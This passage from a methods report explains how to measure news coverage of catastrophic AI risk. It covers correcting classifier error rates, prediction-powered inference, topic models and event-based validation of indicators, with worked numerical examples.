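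Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same mistake when one AI model grades the answers of two others. He measured the grader's error rates on one model's answers and reused them for the other's. On a set of biology questions, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In some simulations, reusing error rates gave worse estimates than making no correction. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between years.

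The number of texts to code in each period follows from the variance of the corrected share. For an archive of n texts, with m₁ hand-coded texts inside the category and m₀ outside it, Lee and colleagues give

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] ÷ (r − f)²

where p is the measured share, θ the corrected share, f the false positive rate and r the recall. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For a very large archive, a true share of 3% and the classifier from the start of this section, the margins in percentage points are:

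| Hand-coded texts per period | Relevant texts among them | Margin, classifier with correction | Margin, hand-coding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | ±1.7 | ±2.4 |
| 500 | 15 | ±1.1 | ±1.5 |
| 1,000 | 30 | ±0.8 | ±1.1 |
| 2,000 | 60 | ±0.5 | ±0.7 |
| 5,000 | 150 | ±0.3 | ±0.5 |

A good classifier helps about as much here as doubling the number of hand-coded texts. Comparing the share between two periods takes more texts than estimating the share in one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%, an analyst would need about 2,300 hand-coded texts from each year with the classifier, or 5,300 without it. A rise from 1% to 10% would be obvious with 200.

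About nine tenths of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. Even if a classifier wrongly flags none of 300 irrelevant texts, its false positive rate could still be 1%. If the true share is also 1%, that rate would produce about as many false positives as there are relevant texts. Small samples also make the simple margin of error unreliable, so Lee and colleagues add one imaginary right label and one imaginary wrong label to each group before calculating it.

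Statements from the same article resemble each other, so the real margin of error is wider than the formula gives. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles this by resampling. For news, this would mean drawing whole articles at random with replacement, drawing new error rates from the range the hand-coded sample allows, and calculating the corrected share. The middle 95% of the results from 10,000 repetitions would form the interval.

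### Design-based supervised learning

Reading 1,000 random articles to find 30 relevant ones is wasteful, and an analyst would rather spend more time on articles that the classifier flagged. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method that allows this, provided that the analyst decides in advance how likely each text is to be chosen for hand-coding. That probability must be known and above zero for every text. The steps are:

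1. Run the language model on all the texts.
2. Draw the hand-coded sample with the chosen probabilities, and have people label it.
3. Divide the texts into groups, for example five. For each group, train a second model on the hand-coded texts in the other groups to predict the human label from the language model's label and anything else known about the text.
4. Give every text a corrected label, called a pseudo-outcome.
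5. Average the pseudo-outcomes to get the share, or use them in a regression.

The formula for the pseudo-outcome is

pseudo-outcome = prediction + (R ÷ π) × (human label − prediction)

where R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of choosing it. Texts that nobody read keep their prediction. A hand-coded text with a wrong prediction also stands in for similar texts that nobody checked.

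In a simple example, a classifier flags 400 of 10,000 articles, and its own labels serve as the predictions. People read half of the flagged articles and one in 20 of the others. They find 50 mistakes among the 200 flagged articles and 2 missed articles among the other 480. Each mistake gets a pseudo-outcome of 1 + 2 × (0 − 1) = −1, and each missed article gets 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20. The pseudo-outcomes for all 10,000 articles add up to 400 − 100 + 40 = 340, so the estimated share is 3.4%. A value of 20 makes no sense as a label for one article, but the average is correct.

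The number of missed articles is the most uncertain part of the estimate. Finding 2 in a sample of 480 suggests 40 in the whole archive, but is consistent with anything from about 5 to 140. The analyst could reduce this uncertainty by reading more of the unflagged articles that contain words such as "extinction" or "bioweapon". *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) does something similar for social media posts, using a risk score to help choose which posts to check, but not to label them.

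Egami and colleagues tested their method on 17 labelling tasks with 100 human labels each. For misinformation, the language model agreed with the human labels on 77.6% of texts, but its uncorrected estimate of the share was off by 9 percentage points on average, and the 95% interval contained the true share in fewer than 1% of trials. With the correction, the average error was close to zero and the interval contained the true share in 96% of trials. The typical error of a single estimate was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for hand-coding alone. For toxic language, the model was right only 56.6% of the time, and the typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for hand-coding alone. The correction protects against bias from a bad classifier, but it adds little precision to hand-coding when the classifier's labels carry little information.

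### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a simpler formula for a random hand-coded sample:

true share = classifier's share in the archive − (classifier's share in the sample − human share in the sample)

Suppose a classifier flags 4.5% of an archive of 100,000 articles. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 50, while people who read the whole sample label 38 as relevant. The classifier overstates the sample's share by 1.2 points, and subtracting that from 4.5% gives an estimate of 3.3% for the archive.

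The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ n + variance of the classifier's labels ÷ N)

with n texts in the sample and N in the archive. An error is the classifier's label minus the human one, so it is 1 for a wrongly flagged article, −1 for a missed one and 0 when they agree. With 14 wrongly flagged and 2 missed articles, the interval runs from 2.5% to 4.1%. Hand-coding alone would give 2.6% to 5.0%. With a random sample and the classifier's labels as the predictions, design-based supervised learning gives the same estimate.

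How much the method reduces the number of labels needed depends on the classifier and the task. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it. In an analysis of health insurance, they needed 5,569 instead of 6,653.

With a poor classifier, the method can be less precise than hand-coding alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ:

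true share = human share in the sample + λ × (classifier's share in the archive − classifier's share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the classifier. The program picks the weight that makes the interval narrowest. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) proposes another refinement, replacing the language model's yes or no with the probability it assigns to each category. An article that the model rates 45% likely to be about catastrophe then counts for more than one it rates at 2%, although both would get the label "no".

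A hand-coded sample from 2023 cannot correct a 2026 share with this formula, even if the classifier's recall and false positive rate haven't changed. How much a classifier overstates the share depends on the true share, as the first table shows. Rogan–Gladen accounts for this, but it still requires error rates that hold in 2026.

### Misclassification models

An analyst may want to know whether tabloids write more about extinction than other newspapers do, or whether such coverage rose after a particular event. Classification errors distort these comparisons most when they differ between the groups or periods being compared. A classifier that mistakes sensational language for discussion of catastrophe would wrongly flag more tabloid articles, and the comparison would partly measure writing style.

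TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, give the example of a widely used program for detecting toxic comments, which agreed with human labels on 92% of 448,000 comments. The program wrongly flagged comments more often when they mentioned race or ethnicity. When they analyzed the program's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, but the human labels showed no such relationship.

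Their remedy fits two models at once. The main model describes how the probability that an article is relevant depends on, say, the newspaper and the year. The error model describes how the probability of a flag depends on whether the article is really relevant, and also on the newspaper and the year. Hand-coded articles inform both models directly. For an article that nobody has read, the program considers both possibilities:

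P(flag) = P(flag if relevant) × P(relevant) + P(flag if not relevant) × P(not relevant)

It then searches for the values that make all the observed labels most likely. It uses the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction but lets every probability differ between newspapers and years.

In simulations with classifiers that were about 73% accurate, TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that using the raw labels could reverse the direction of an effect, while their method recovered it with a few hundred human labels. Their method assumes a correct model of the classifier's errors, so the result can be wrong if that model leaves out something that matters, such as a difference between headlines and full articles. Design-based supervised learning relies on how the analyst drew the sample, so it doesn't need a correct model of the errors.

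Few researchers use any of these methods. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that classified texts automatically. Most of the studies reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for classification errors.

### How often uncorrected labels mislead

The 18 models in Baumann and colleagues' study reached the wrong conclusion in 31% to 50% of tests. GPT-4o, the best of them, found a difference in 26% of cases where none existed, compared with the 5% or so expected at the usual threshold. It missed 32% of real differences and got the direction wrong in 4%. When it did detect a real difference, its estimate of the size was off by about 40% on average. This error in size may matter most here, because a claim that coverage of extinction has doubled is a claim about size. Someone choosing freely among the models and prompts could have hidden 98% of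 the real effects and reversed 68%.

They then tried 21 ways of using human labels to reduce these errors. With only 100 human labels and no language model, the rate of false discoveries was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also reduced false discoveries, but they raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, hand-coding alone was wrong about 20% of the time and beat every method that used a model.

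This case against correction is weaker for a news archive than for their test data. They used at most 10,000 texts per task, and the hand-coded sample could make up as much as 70% of them, which left the model little to add. In an archive of 100,000 articles, the model covers far more texts that nobody will code by hand. The classifier's quality still limits the gain from correction, as Egami and colleagues' results for toxic language show.

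Hand-coding alone also has drawbacks. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) describes an imagined researcher who relies only on hand-coding. The resulting share is unbiased only if the codebook is complete, and the work takes about two years, including the time to get a grant. No correction can fix a codebook that leaves unclear whether an engineered pandemic counts as catastrophic AI risk.

Work from 2026 confirms that the choice of model still affects results. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) had eight language models score texts from an experiment on argumentative writing in science, and the estimated effect of the experiment ranged from 0.11 to 0.22 depending on the model. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that some models flagged too little text as hate speech, and so would understate how common it is, while others flagged too much. It recommends comparing at least two combinations of model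 and prompt before making any claim about prevalence. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests that researchers commit to running their analysis on the next model released, because they cannot have tried it beforehand.

Researchers have also tried to do without human labels. According to *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), Egami and Shin have shown that an analyst can work out the error rates of three or more models from their labels alone, if the models' errors are independent given the true label and the text's features. That condition is doubtful for warnings about AI. The models that labelled French headlines for "threat framing" agreed with one another more than with the human coders, and this method could treat such shared errors as correct labels.

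All the other corrections treat the human label as the truth. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* questions this, because trained people and recent models tend to disagree about the same ambiguous texts. It proposes reporting a range instead of a single corrected figure, and using disagreement among models to gauge how many texts are ambiguous. In a simple version, if 3% of AI articles are flagged as being about catastrophe by every model and 5% are flagged by at least one, the analyst would report a share of 3% to 5%.

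## Topic models

Unlike a classifier, a topic model does not require a definition of catastrophic AI risk at the start. It groups words that tend to appear in the same texts, and the analyst then decides what each group is about. This helps in finding out what an archive contains, but it is a disadvantage in following one rare subject, because the model may never form a group for it.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

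The best-known topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), dates from 2003. In LDA, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and an article is a mixture of topics. The model assumes that every article came about in three steps:

1. Chance sets the article's mixture of topics, for example 30% danger and 70% products.
2. For each word position, chance picks a topic from that mixture.
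3. Chance then picks a word from that topic's list.

Nobody writes like this, and the model ignores word order completely. But the assumption gives every word a probability:

P(word in article) = sum over all topics of (topic's share of the article × word's probability in the topic)

In this invented example, there are two topics and only four words:

| Word | Danger topic | Product topic | Article with 30% danger, 70% products |
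|---|---|---|---|
| extinction | 40% | 0% | 12% |
| risk | 40% | 10% | 19% |
| chatbot | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| launch | 10% | 40% | 31% |

The 19% for "risk" is 0.3 × 40% plus 0.7 × 10%.

A real program has to infer the topics from the words alone. One common method first assigns every word a random topic. It then goes through the archive many times and reassigns each word, favouring topics that are already common in that article and that often contain that word. In the example, an occurrence of "risk" would go to the danger topic with a probability of 12 ÷ 19, or 63%. Words that often appear together gradually end up in the same topic. The analyst supplies labels such as "danger", because the program doesn't name its topics.

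The analyst also has to choose the number of topics and prepare the text. For the *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk, Shen removed common words, reduced the rest to their basic forms and joined words that occurred side by side at least 10 times, such as "data center". Shen also dropped terms that appeared in fewer than 10 articles or in more than half of them, which left 23,031 terms. Minimum counts like these can remove a new phrase for catastrophic risk just when it starts to spread.

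### From topic shares to a time series

Once every article has its topic mixture, the analyst can add up or average a topic's shares for each period. Suppose the danger topic makes up 60%, 20% and 0% of three articles in one month. Its total is 0.8 articles and its average is 27%. The next month has six articles, with shares of 60%, 30%, 10%, 0%, 0% and 0%. The total rises to 1.0, but the average falls to 17%. The total measures volume, while the average measures share and has the usual drawback that the shares of all topics must sum to one.

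Shen uses daily totals, so the series still include general attention to AI. All four published series fluctuated more after late 2022, and their unexpected daily changes were positively correlated (0.18 to 0.41). Shen attributes this to events that touch on several kinds of risk, but an unusually large number of AI articles on a given day would also raise all four series.

Small shares in irrelevant articles can also inflate a topic's total. Suppose 300 of 10,000 AI articles discuss extinction and devote 40% of their text to it, while the model assigns 1% of each of the other 9,700 to the topic because they contain words such as "threat". Adding up the shares gives the equivalent of 120 articles from the first group and 97 from the second. If the number of irrelevant articles doubles, the total rises by 45% even though no new article discusses extinction. Counting only articles in which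 the topic's share exceeds, say, 20% avoids most of this error but misses articles that discuss extinction briefly.

### Dates, embeddings and chosen keywords

**The structural topic model** extends LDA by letting a topic's expected share depend on facts about the article, such as its date and newspaper. Each topic k gets a score, and the scores become shares that sum to one:

score_k = a_k + b_k × date + c_k × newspaper + random variation

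share_k = exp(score_k) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all topics

A topic model that includes each article's newspaper and date can estimate whether tabloids give more space to a danger topic than other papers do in the same month. It can also let the words of a topic differ between newspapers, so that one paper's "doomsday" and another's "existential risk" can belong to the same topic. Because the model uses the date when it estimates each article's mix of topics, it gives an ambiguous article from a month with much talk of danger a somewhat larger danger share than an identical article from a quiet month.

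**BERTopic** groups embeddings instead of counting words. It compresses the embedding of each text, puts nearby texts into clusters and then looks for words that are typical of each cluster. The usual weight of a word in a cluster is

weight = uses in the cluster × ln(1 + A ÷ uses in all clusters)

where A is the average number of words per cluster. If A is 10,000 and "extinction" appears 50 times in a cluster and 60 times overall, its weight is about 256. "People", with 100 uses in the cluster and 9,000 overall, gets about 75. The clusters can bring together texts that express the same idea in different words, which also helps with posts too short for LDA to learn much from. But each text normally belongs to a single cluster, so an article about a chatbot launch that ends with a warning of extinction counts only as one or the other.

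**Seeded models** let the researcher name some of a topic's words in advance. In keyATM, short for keyword-assisted topic model, a topic with keywords has two word lists, one with every word and one with only the keywords:

P(word in topic) = π × P(word in keyword list) + (1 − π) × P(word in full list)

The program estimates π from the text. With "extinction", "superintelligence" and "loss of control" as keywords, catastrophic risk is much more likely to get its own topic. The full list can still include other words from the same articles, such as the names of companies and scientists, so the topic may shift towards news about them. The result also depends on the researcher's keywords, and King and colleagues found that different people think of very different keywords.

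### What topic models find in AI news

*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied 24,827 English-language articles from 703 outlets, published between January 2018 and November 2023. It used BERTopic to sort the articles into 100 clusters. Two researchers then independently assigned each cluster to one of ten broader topics, based on its typical words and a sample of its articles. The largest topics were corporate technological development (4,798 articles), regulation and security (4,031), business (3,177) and education (2,710).

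None of the ten topics is catastrophic risk, although the collection included articles about it. One from *The Wall Street Journal* discussed how worried people should be about AI's threat to humanity. It would fit best under "Regulation and security", which merges 15 clusters. The four that the paper lists as typical are about American government, cyberattacks and phishing, data security, and the European Union's AI Act. One of the other 11 may have been about extinction.

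The topic peaked in the week of May 7, 2023. Xian and colleagues suggest that a White House meeting with technology executives on May 4 caused the peak. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had left Google days earlier to warn about the technology's dangers, so his warnings may have contributed too. The series cannot show how much, because it counts articles about phishing and articles about human extinction equally.

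The topic's share also differs between countries. It accounted for 35% of Canadian articles and 31% of British ones, while business led in the United States with 21%. Press releases may explain some of that gap, because companies rarely use them to warn that their products could cause a catastrophe. Two American press-release services, PR Newswire and Business Wire, supplied 3,076 items, about an eighth of the collection.

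Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, sorted articles from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* into 14 clusters, using 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021. They gave more weight to words that were frequent in one article but rare in the others. Most clusters correspond to sectors, such as healthcare, business, games, weapons and governance.

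Again, none of the clusters is about catastrophe. The largest, "Robots in Culture", contains 691 articles, and its top words include "robot", "fiction", "book" and "novel". A review of a book on superintelligence could easily have been grouped there with film and art news. The weapons cluster comes closer, with "lethal", "letter" and "ban" among its top words, but much of its coverage is about military drones.

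Articles in the governance cluster rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. This rise may not reflect growing concern about catastrophic risk, since 69% of the governance articles mention data bias and 60% mention surveillance. Nguyen and Hekman did not check for existential risk. Their separate search for dangers covered bias, surveillance, cybercrime and information disorder, and *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data* (Nguyen, 2023) uses much the same four categories. Ryazanov and colleagues criticize the clusters as "largely topical", because they show the area in which AI appears but little about how journalists present it.

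### Topic models of AI risk since 2025

Shen's 2026 study gave catastrophe a better chance, because each of its 7,787 articles contains a word for AI and a word for risk. LDA produced 18 topics. Shen kept 14 of them, then had a program compare each topic's 50 most probable words with the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository and divide the topic among the repository's categories. These are five of the 14:

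| Most probable words | Articles about harm from AI, of 20 read | Assigned category |
|---|---|---|
| google, human, model, system, data | 18 | Misuse 71%, privacy and security 29% |
| trump, president, tiktok, election, call | 11 | Misinformation 36%, social and environmental harm 34%, misuse 30% |
| job, patient, system, employee, data | 15 | Social and environmental harm 100% |
| musk, tesla, facebook, user, meta | 15 | Privacy and security 60%, social and environmental harm 31%, misuse 9% |
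| student, school, fund, university, college | 5 | Misuse 100% |

Every topic had a weight of exactly zero on the category for AI system safety, which includes AI that pursues its own goals. Yet one article Shen read was about a "godfather of AI" who still feared human extinction. That article probably belonged to the first topic in the table, so the published series would have counted it mainly as misuse.

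The misinformation series has a misleading label. It comes entirely from the topic about presidents and elections, and its peaks include the European Union's AI Act, a White House order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the 2023 AI Safety Summit that warns of catastrophic harm. An investor or researcher who trusted the label would have mistaken governments' attention to catastrophe for news about fake information.

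*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) came closer to having a category for catastrophe. The researchers collected 2,594 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers. Their model had 100 topics and estimated whether the language around each one was positive, negative or neutral. Two of the researchers read the 15 most typical words of every topic and assigned the topic to a frame from a list they had written beforehand. One frame, "boon and bane", covers euphoria about AI on its positive side and apocalypse, including extinction, on its negative side.

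Trained coders also labelled the articles by hand. Both methods gave "boon and bane" a similar share of coverage but disagreed about how much of it was positive. The same happened with the most common frame, progress, which the coders rated mostly positive and the model rated mostly negative. Zai and colleagues attribute this to the model's reliance on the tone of word combinations without their context. For example, an article about software that detects cancer is good news about AI but contains negative words. The total for "boon and bane" may therefore be usable, but it combines predictions of paradise and extinction, which the model cannot reliably separate.

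Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, combined topic models with close reading of English and Spanish news from 2019 to 2024. One of the six narratives they identified is "AI versus human". That label could cover extinction, job losses or AI-generated art, so its frequency would not measure attention to catastrophic risk.

### Clusters that mixed different harms

Allaham and colleagues gave up on clustering statements about harm because their clusters mixed different harms, even though such statements ought to be easier to cluster than whole articles. They checked 212 clusters by reading two statements from each. These clusters contained 80% of the statements, about 180 per cluster.

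This test is weak because even if 90% of a cluster concerned one harm, two statements drawn at random from it would concern different harms 18% of the time. Across 212 such clusters, that would produce about 38 mixed pairs. Allaham and colleagues do not report how many pairs were mixed. GPT-4o later labelled 1,647 statements as existential, enough to fill nine clusters of average size. Statements about extinction use unusual vocabulary, so some clusters may have captured them well even though the method failed for privacy or bias.

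### Why catastrophe rarely gets its own topic

Giving a small part of the text its own topic improves a model's fit only slightly. Suppose 7% of articles about AI's harms mention existential risk and devote a fifth of their words to it. The subject then makes up 1.4% of the text. With 18 topics, the average topic covers 5.6%, and it would take about 70 topics for the average to fall to 1.4%. Topics can differ in size, but splitting business news into two topics usually improves the fit more than separating scientists' statements about extinction from their other statements.

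Topic models also group texts by vocabulary rather than by type of harm. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years, but in Shen's model his name is among the top words of a topic about Tesla and social media. An article about his warnings could fall into that topic because it names his companies as well. A model can also group unrelated harms together because they involve the same use of AI, as happened in the clusters of Allaham and colleagues.

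The number of topics and the random starting point change the result. Shen tested 16 numbers of topics, from 10 to 40, with five random starts each. The choice depended on whether a topic's top words tend to occur in similar contexts, whether different topics have different top words, and whether the topics reappear from another random start. A common way to compare two topics is

Jaccard similarity = words on both lists ÷ words on either list

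Two lists of 25 words with 15 in common score 0.43, which is the 15 shared words divided by the 35 distinct words in the two lists. The most coherent model had 24 topics, but the one with 18 was almost as coherent and the most stable. A model does not score higher on any of these criteria for giving extinction its own topic. Even the chosen model has a topic that combines data centres with drugs and patients.

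Xian and colleagues chose the number of clusters less strictly. They plotted how tightly the articles fit their clusters for up to 300 clusters, and the improvement leveled off at around 50. They used 100 to get finer distinctions. That is reasonable when people will merge the clusters by hand, but a different number could have moved articles into other topics and changed the size of a peak.

A topic's meaning can also shift over time while its word list stays fixed. In Shen's series for privacy and security, early peaks came from the CIA's hacking of Samsung televisions and the misuse of Facebook data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. From 2023, the series increasingly reflected AI phishing and deepfake impersonation. A topic with "humanity" and "robot" as its top words could consist of film reviews in 2016 and scientists' warnings in 2023, and a chart would show both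 as one continuous line.

Updating the series is also difficult. Refitting the model each year with new articles changes the topics and therefore the figures for past years. Applying the old model to new articles keeps the past figures the same, but the model ignores every word outside its original vocabulary. Anyone who publishes a regular index has to accept one of these drawbacks or keep both versions and compare them.

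### What topic models are good for

Topic models are much better at showing what a keyword search has returned. In Xian and colleagues' study, a search for the names of language models also returned articles about palms, because Google had a model called PaLM. They fixed this by also requiring the company's name, and the clustering then revealed more irrelevant material. The ten topics contain 82 of the 100 clusters and 22,229 of the articles, which leaves out about 2,600.

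Shen likewise removed four topics in which at most 3 of the 20 articles read were about harm from AI. Two of them covered stock markets and analysts' forecasts, where words such as "risk" and "uncertainty" are routine. Removing whole topics eliminates many accidental matches at once, but it can also remove relevant articles. The top words of another discarded topic include "book", "author", "story" and "human", and a review of a book about human extinction might well be assigned to that topic.

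The same approach can reveal meanings that no one thought to list. An analyst could fit a model to each year's articles containing "AI safety" and read the most typical articles in every topic. Topics about content moderation, self-driving cars or a renamed government institute would stand out, and so would new words for catastrophe. The analyst could then add those words to the search string and the unwanted meanings to the classifier's codebook. Mixed or unstable topics would have little effect on the counts, which come from the search or the classifier.

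### Testing topics with human judges

*Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (Ying, Montgomery and Stewart, 2021) reviews how political scientists check topic models. It finds that thorough checks have become rarer, or at least that papers seldom report them, even though researchers often use topics as measurements. It recommends having online workers judge the topics, with tests that build on an earlier one by Chang and coauthors.

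In that earlier test, a person sees several top words from one topic and one word from elsewhere, and has to find the intruder. This is easy when the words are "extinction", "humanity", "superintelligence", "threat", "survival" and "invoice". If the topic's own words have little in common, people do no better than guessing, which with six words would be right one time in six. Ying and colleagues use sets of words instead of single words, since a few top words may not represent a topic fairly.

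They also test the researcher's label. Workers read a text and choose either the label that fits it best or the one that does not fit. A topic can pass the first test but fail this one. For example, the words "president", "election", "political" and "government" clearly belong together, but few people would label the group "misinformation".

Agreement between researchers is a weaker check. Xian and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 for their cluster labels, and Zai and colleagues report a similar statistic of 0.83. These figures measure whether two people gave clusters or word lists the same names, not how many articles fit those names. In Nguyen and Hekman's study, two people read 210 articles, and their labels matched the program's in 90% of cases. But those labels were for sectors, so the match is no evidence that any cluster could measure attention to catastrophe.

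To measure attention to catastrophic risk with a topic, an analyst would have to treat the topic like a classifier. The analyst would choose the minimum topic share at which an article counts, have people label a random sample of AI articles from each year, including articles below that minimum, and calculate precision and recall. Repeating the analysis with five random starts and several numbers of topics would show whether the trend depends on those choices. If extinction has its own topic in only two of the five runs, the analyst should use a seeded model or a classifier instead.

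## How the methods compare on the same data and on known events

When two methods disagree on a real archive, it is hard to tell which one is wrong, because nobody knows how many of the articles are truly about catastrophic AI risk. In an invented archive, the creator sets the true numbers, so each method can be checked against them. On real data, the best available substitute is to check how an indicator behaves in weeks when the major news events are well known.

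### Every method on one invented archive

Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 AI articles in year 1 and 6,000 in year 2, and 20 and then 180 of them are truly about catastrophic AI risk. The volume grows ninefold, while the share rises 1.5-fold, from 2% to 3%. An analyst tries four ways of finding the relevant articles:

- A broad keyword search finds 50% of them. Its false positive rate rises from 1% to 5% as the phrase acquires new meanings.
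- A narrow keyword search finds 40%, with a steady false positive rate of 0.2%.
- A classifier finds 95%, with a steady false positive rate of 1.2%.
- A topic model produces a broad "risk and regulation" topic that takes in 60% of the relevant articles and 10% of the others.

Each sum in the table gives the relevant articles first and the wrongly selected ones second.

| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth in volume | Growth in share |
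|---|---|---|---|---|
| True numbers | 20 (2.0%) | 180 (3.0%) | 9.0-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Broad keyword search | 10 + 9.8 = 19.8 (2.0%) | 90 + 291 = 381 (6.4%) | 19.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Narrow keyword search | 8 + 2.0 = 10.0 (1.0%) | 72 + 11.6 = 83.6 (1.4%) | 8.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Classifier | 19 + 11.8 = 30.8 (3.1%) | 171 + 69.8 = 240.8 (4.0%) | 7.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Classifier, corrected | 20 (2.0%) | 180 (3.0%) | 9.0-fold | 1.5-fold |
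| Topic model | 12 + 98 = 110 (11.0%) | 108 + 582 = 690 (11.5%) | 6.3-fold | 1.05-fold |

The broad search returns almost the right number of articles in year 1 because it adds about as many wrong articles as it misses relevant ones. An analyst who checked that year's total against a careful hand count would trust the search, but a year later its total would be twice the true number. Dividing by the number of AI articles corrects for their sixfold growth but not for the fivefold growth in the error rate, so the share still seems to triple.

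Multiplying each year's count by that year's precision (51%, then 24%) would give 10 and 90 articles. These are half the true numbers, but they show the correct ninefold growth.

The narrow search comes closer to the true trend than the uncorrected classifier does, although it misses most of the relevant articles. However, changes in vocabulary can distort its results. If writers switched to other words and its recall fell from 40% to 25%, the measured share would fall slightly.

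The topic's share of AI coverage hardly reflects the change. With these error rates, it equals 10% plus half of the true share, so tripling the true share from 2% to 6% would raise the topic's share only from 11% to 13%.

The corrected classifier is exactly right because the example supplies its exact error rates, which a real analyst would have to estimate. The analyst could read all 1,000 articles from year 1, which makes a classifier unnecessary for that year, and a random 1,000 from year 2. The margin of error for year 2 would then be about 0.9 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 2.1% to 3.9%, which is consistent with anything from almost no growth to nearly a doubling. The same correction applied to the topic would also give 3% on average, but its margin of about 4 points is too wide to be useful.

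The comparison also favours the classifier because it keeps the classifier's error rates constant. If the false positive rate doubled in year 2, correcting with the old rates would give 2.1-fold growth in share.

Regression cannot correct errors in the article counts. If the coefficient were 0.8, the true ninefold increase in risk articles would be 2.1 times the increase predicted from the growth of AI coverage, but the increase measured by the broad search would be 4.6 times the prediction.

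### Cost, data and typical failures

| Method | Data needed | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow search terms | A searchable archive or a search index | Hours, plus labelled texts to test the string | New vocabulary lowers recall |
| Dividing by AI coverage | A total for all AI items | A second search | The share falls when product news grows |
| Regression or forecast | Dozens of weeks or months before the event, and control topics | Days of statistical work | The event also raises the control |
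| Classifier | Full texts and a codebook | Weeks of labelling to test it | False positives outnumber a rare category |
| Correction of a classifier | Hand-coded texts from every period | More labelling each period | Error rates go out of date |
| Topic model | Full texts | Days of reading to name and check topics | Catastrophe shares a topic with other subjects |

People's time is the main resource these methods require. At three minutes an article, one person needs 50 hours to label 1,000 articles, and two independent coders need 100 hours in total. Reading 20 articles for each of 18 topics, as Shen did, would take 18 hours at that speed.

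The programs themselves are cheap to run, even every day. The OECD has used language models for its monitor of AI incidents since November 2024, and analyses about 1,000 AI events a day. A small model, GPT-4o mini, first discards events that seem unrelated to harm, and the larger GPT-4o checks the rest. The models also label the individual articles, and if most articles about an event get a different label from the event itself, the monitor changes the event's label to match. This reduces the effect of a single odd summary, but no later step can recover an event that the small model has discarded.

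An analyst with both news and search data could label only the news articles and then check whether search volume changes in the same weeks as the news coverage.

### Testing an indicator on events

A sound indicator of attention to catastrophic AI risk should jump when catastrophe is the news and stay flat when AI is in the news for other reasons. Five events suggest themselves, but other news complicates every one of them:

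| Event | Expected share | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 | Flat | New audiences may come across the risk for the first time |
| Letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI, March 22, 2023 | Jump | OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier |
| Statement on extinction from the Center for AI Safety, May 30, 2023 | Jump | The chipmaker Nvidia's value passed $1 trillion the same day |
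| The Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap model shakes AI shares, late January 2025 | Flat | The International AI Safety Report came out on January 29 |
| Jacob Coxon resigns from the AI company Anthropic with a warning, September 8, 2026 | Jump | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out at about the same time |

The expected results apply to the share, not the volume. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the number of articles about AI and danger rose several-fold after ChatGPT's release, so an accurate measure of volume should have risen too.

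GPT-4 does the most damage to these tests, because it raised AI coverage just before the pause letter and was also the letter's point of comparison. The letter asked companies to stop training anything more powerful. Four invented weeks show what a launch of this kind does to the test:

| Week | AI articles | Articles about catastrophe | Volume, compared with ordinary week | Share, compared with ordinary week | Articles above forecast |
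|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Extinction warning | 150 | 18 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 15 |
| Product launch | 400 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 450 | 25 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 15 |

If a jump means at least a doubling, the volume jumps in all three unusual weeks, including the one with only a product launch. The share jumps in the week with only a warning but not in the week with both a warning and a launch, even though that week has the most articles about catastrophe. In this example, a forecast from control topics correctly predicts 10 articles about catastrophe in any launch week, so the estimated effect of the warning is 15 articles with or without a launch. This method works only if the new launch resembles past ones, and GPT-4 was an unusually large launch.

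The warnings also used different words. The pause letter referred to "loss of control of our civilization", and the 2023 statement referred to "extinction". Coxon wrote in a post that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Garfinkle, 2026, *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*). Because the wording differed, a search for any one of these phrases could do well on one event and badly on the other two, regardless of how much public attention each received.

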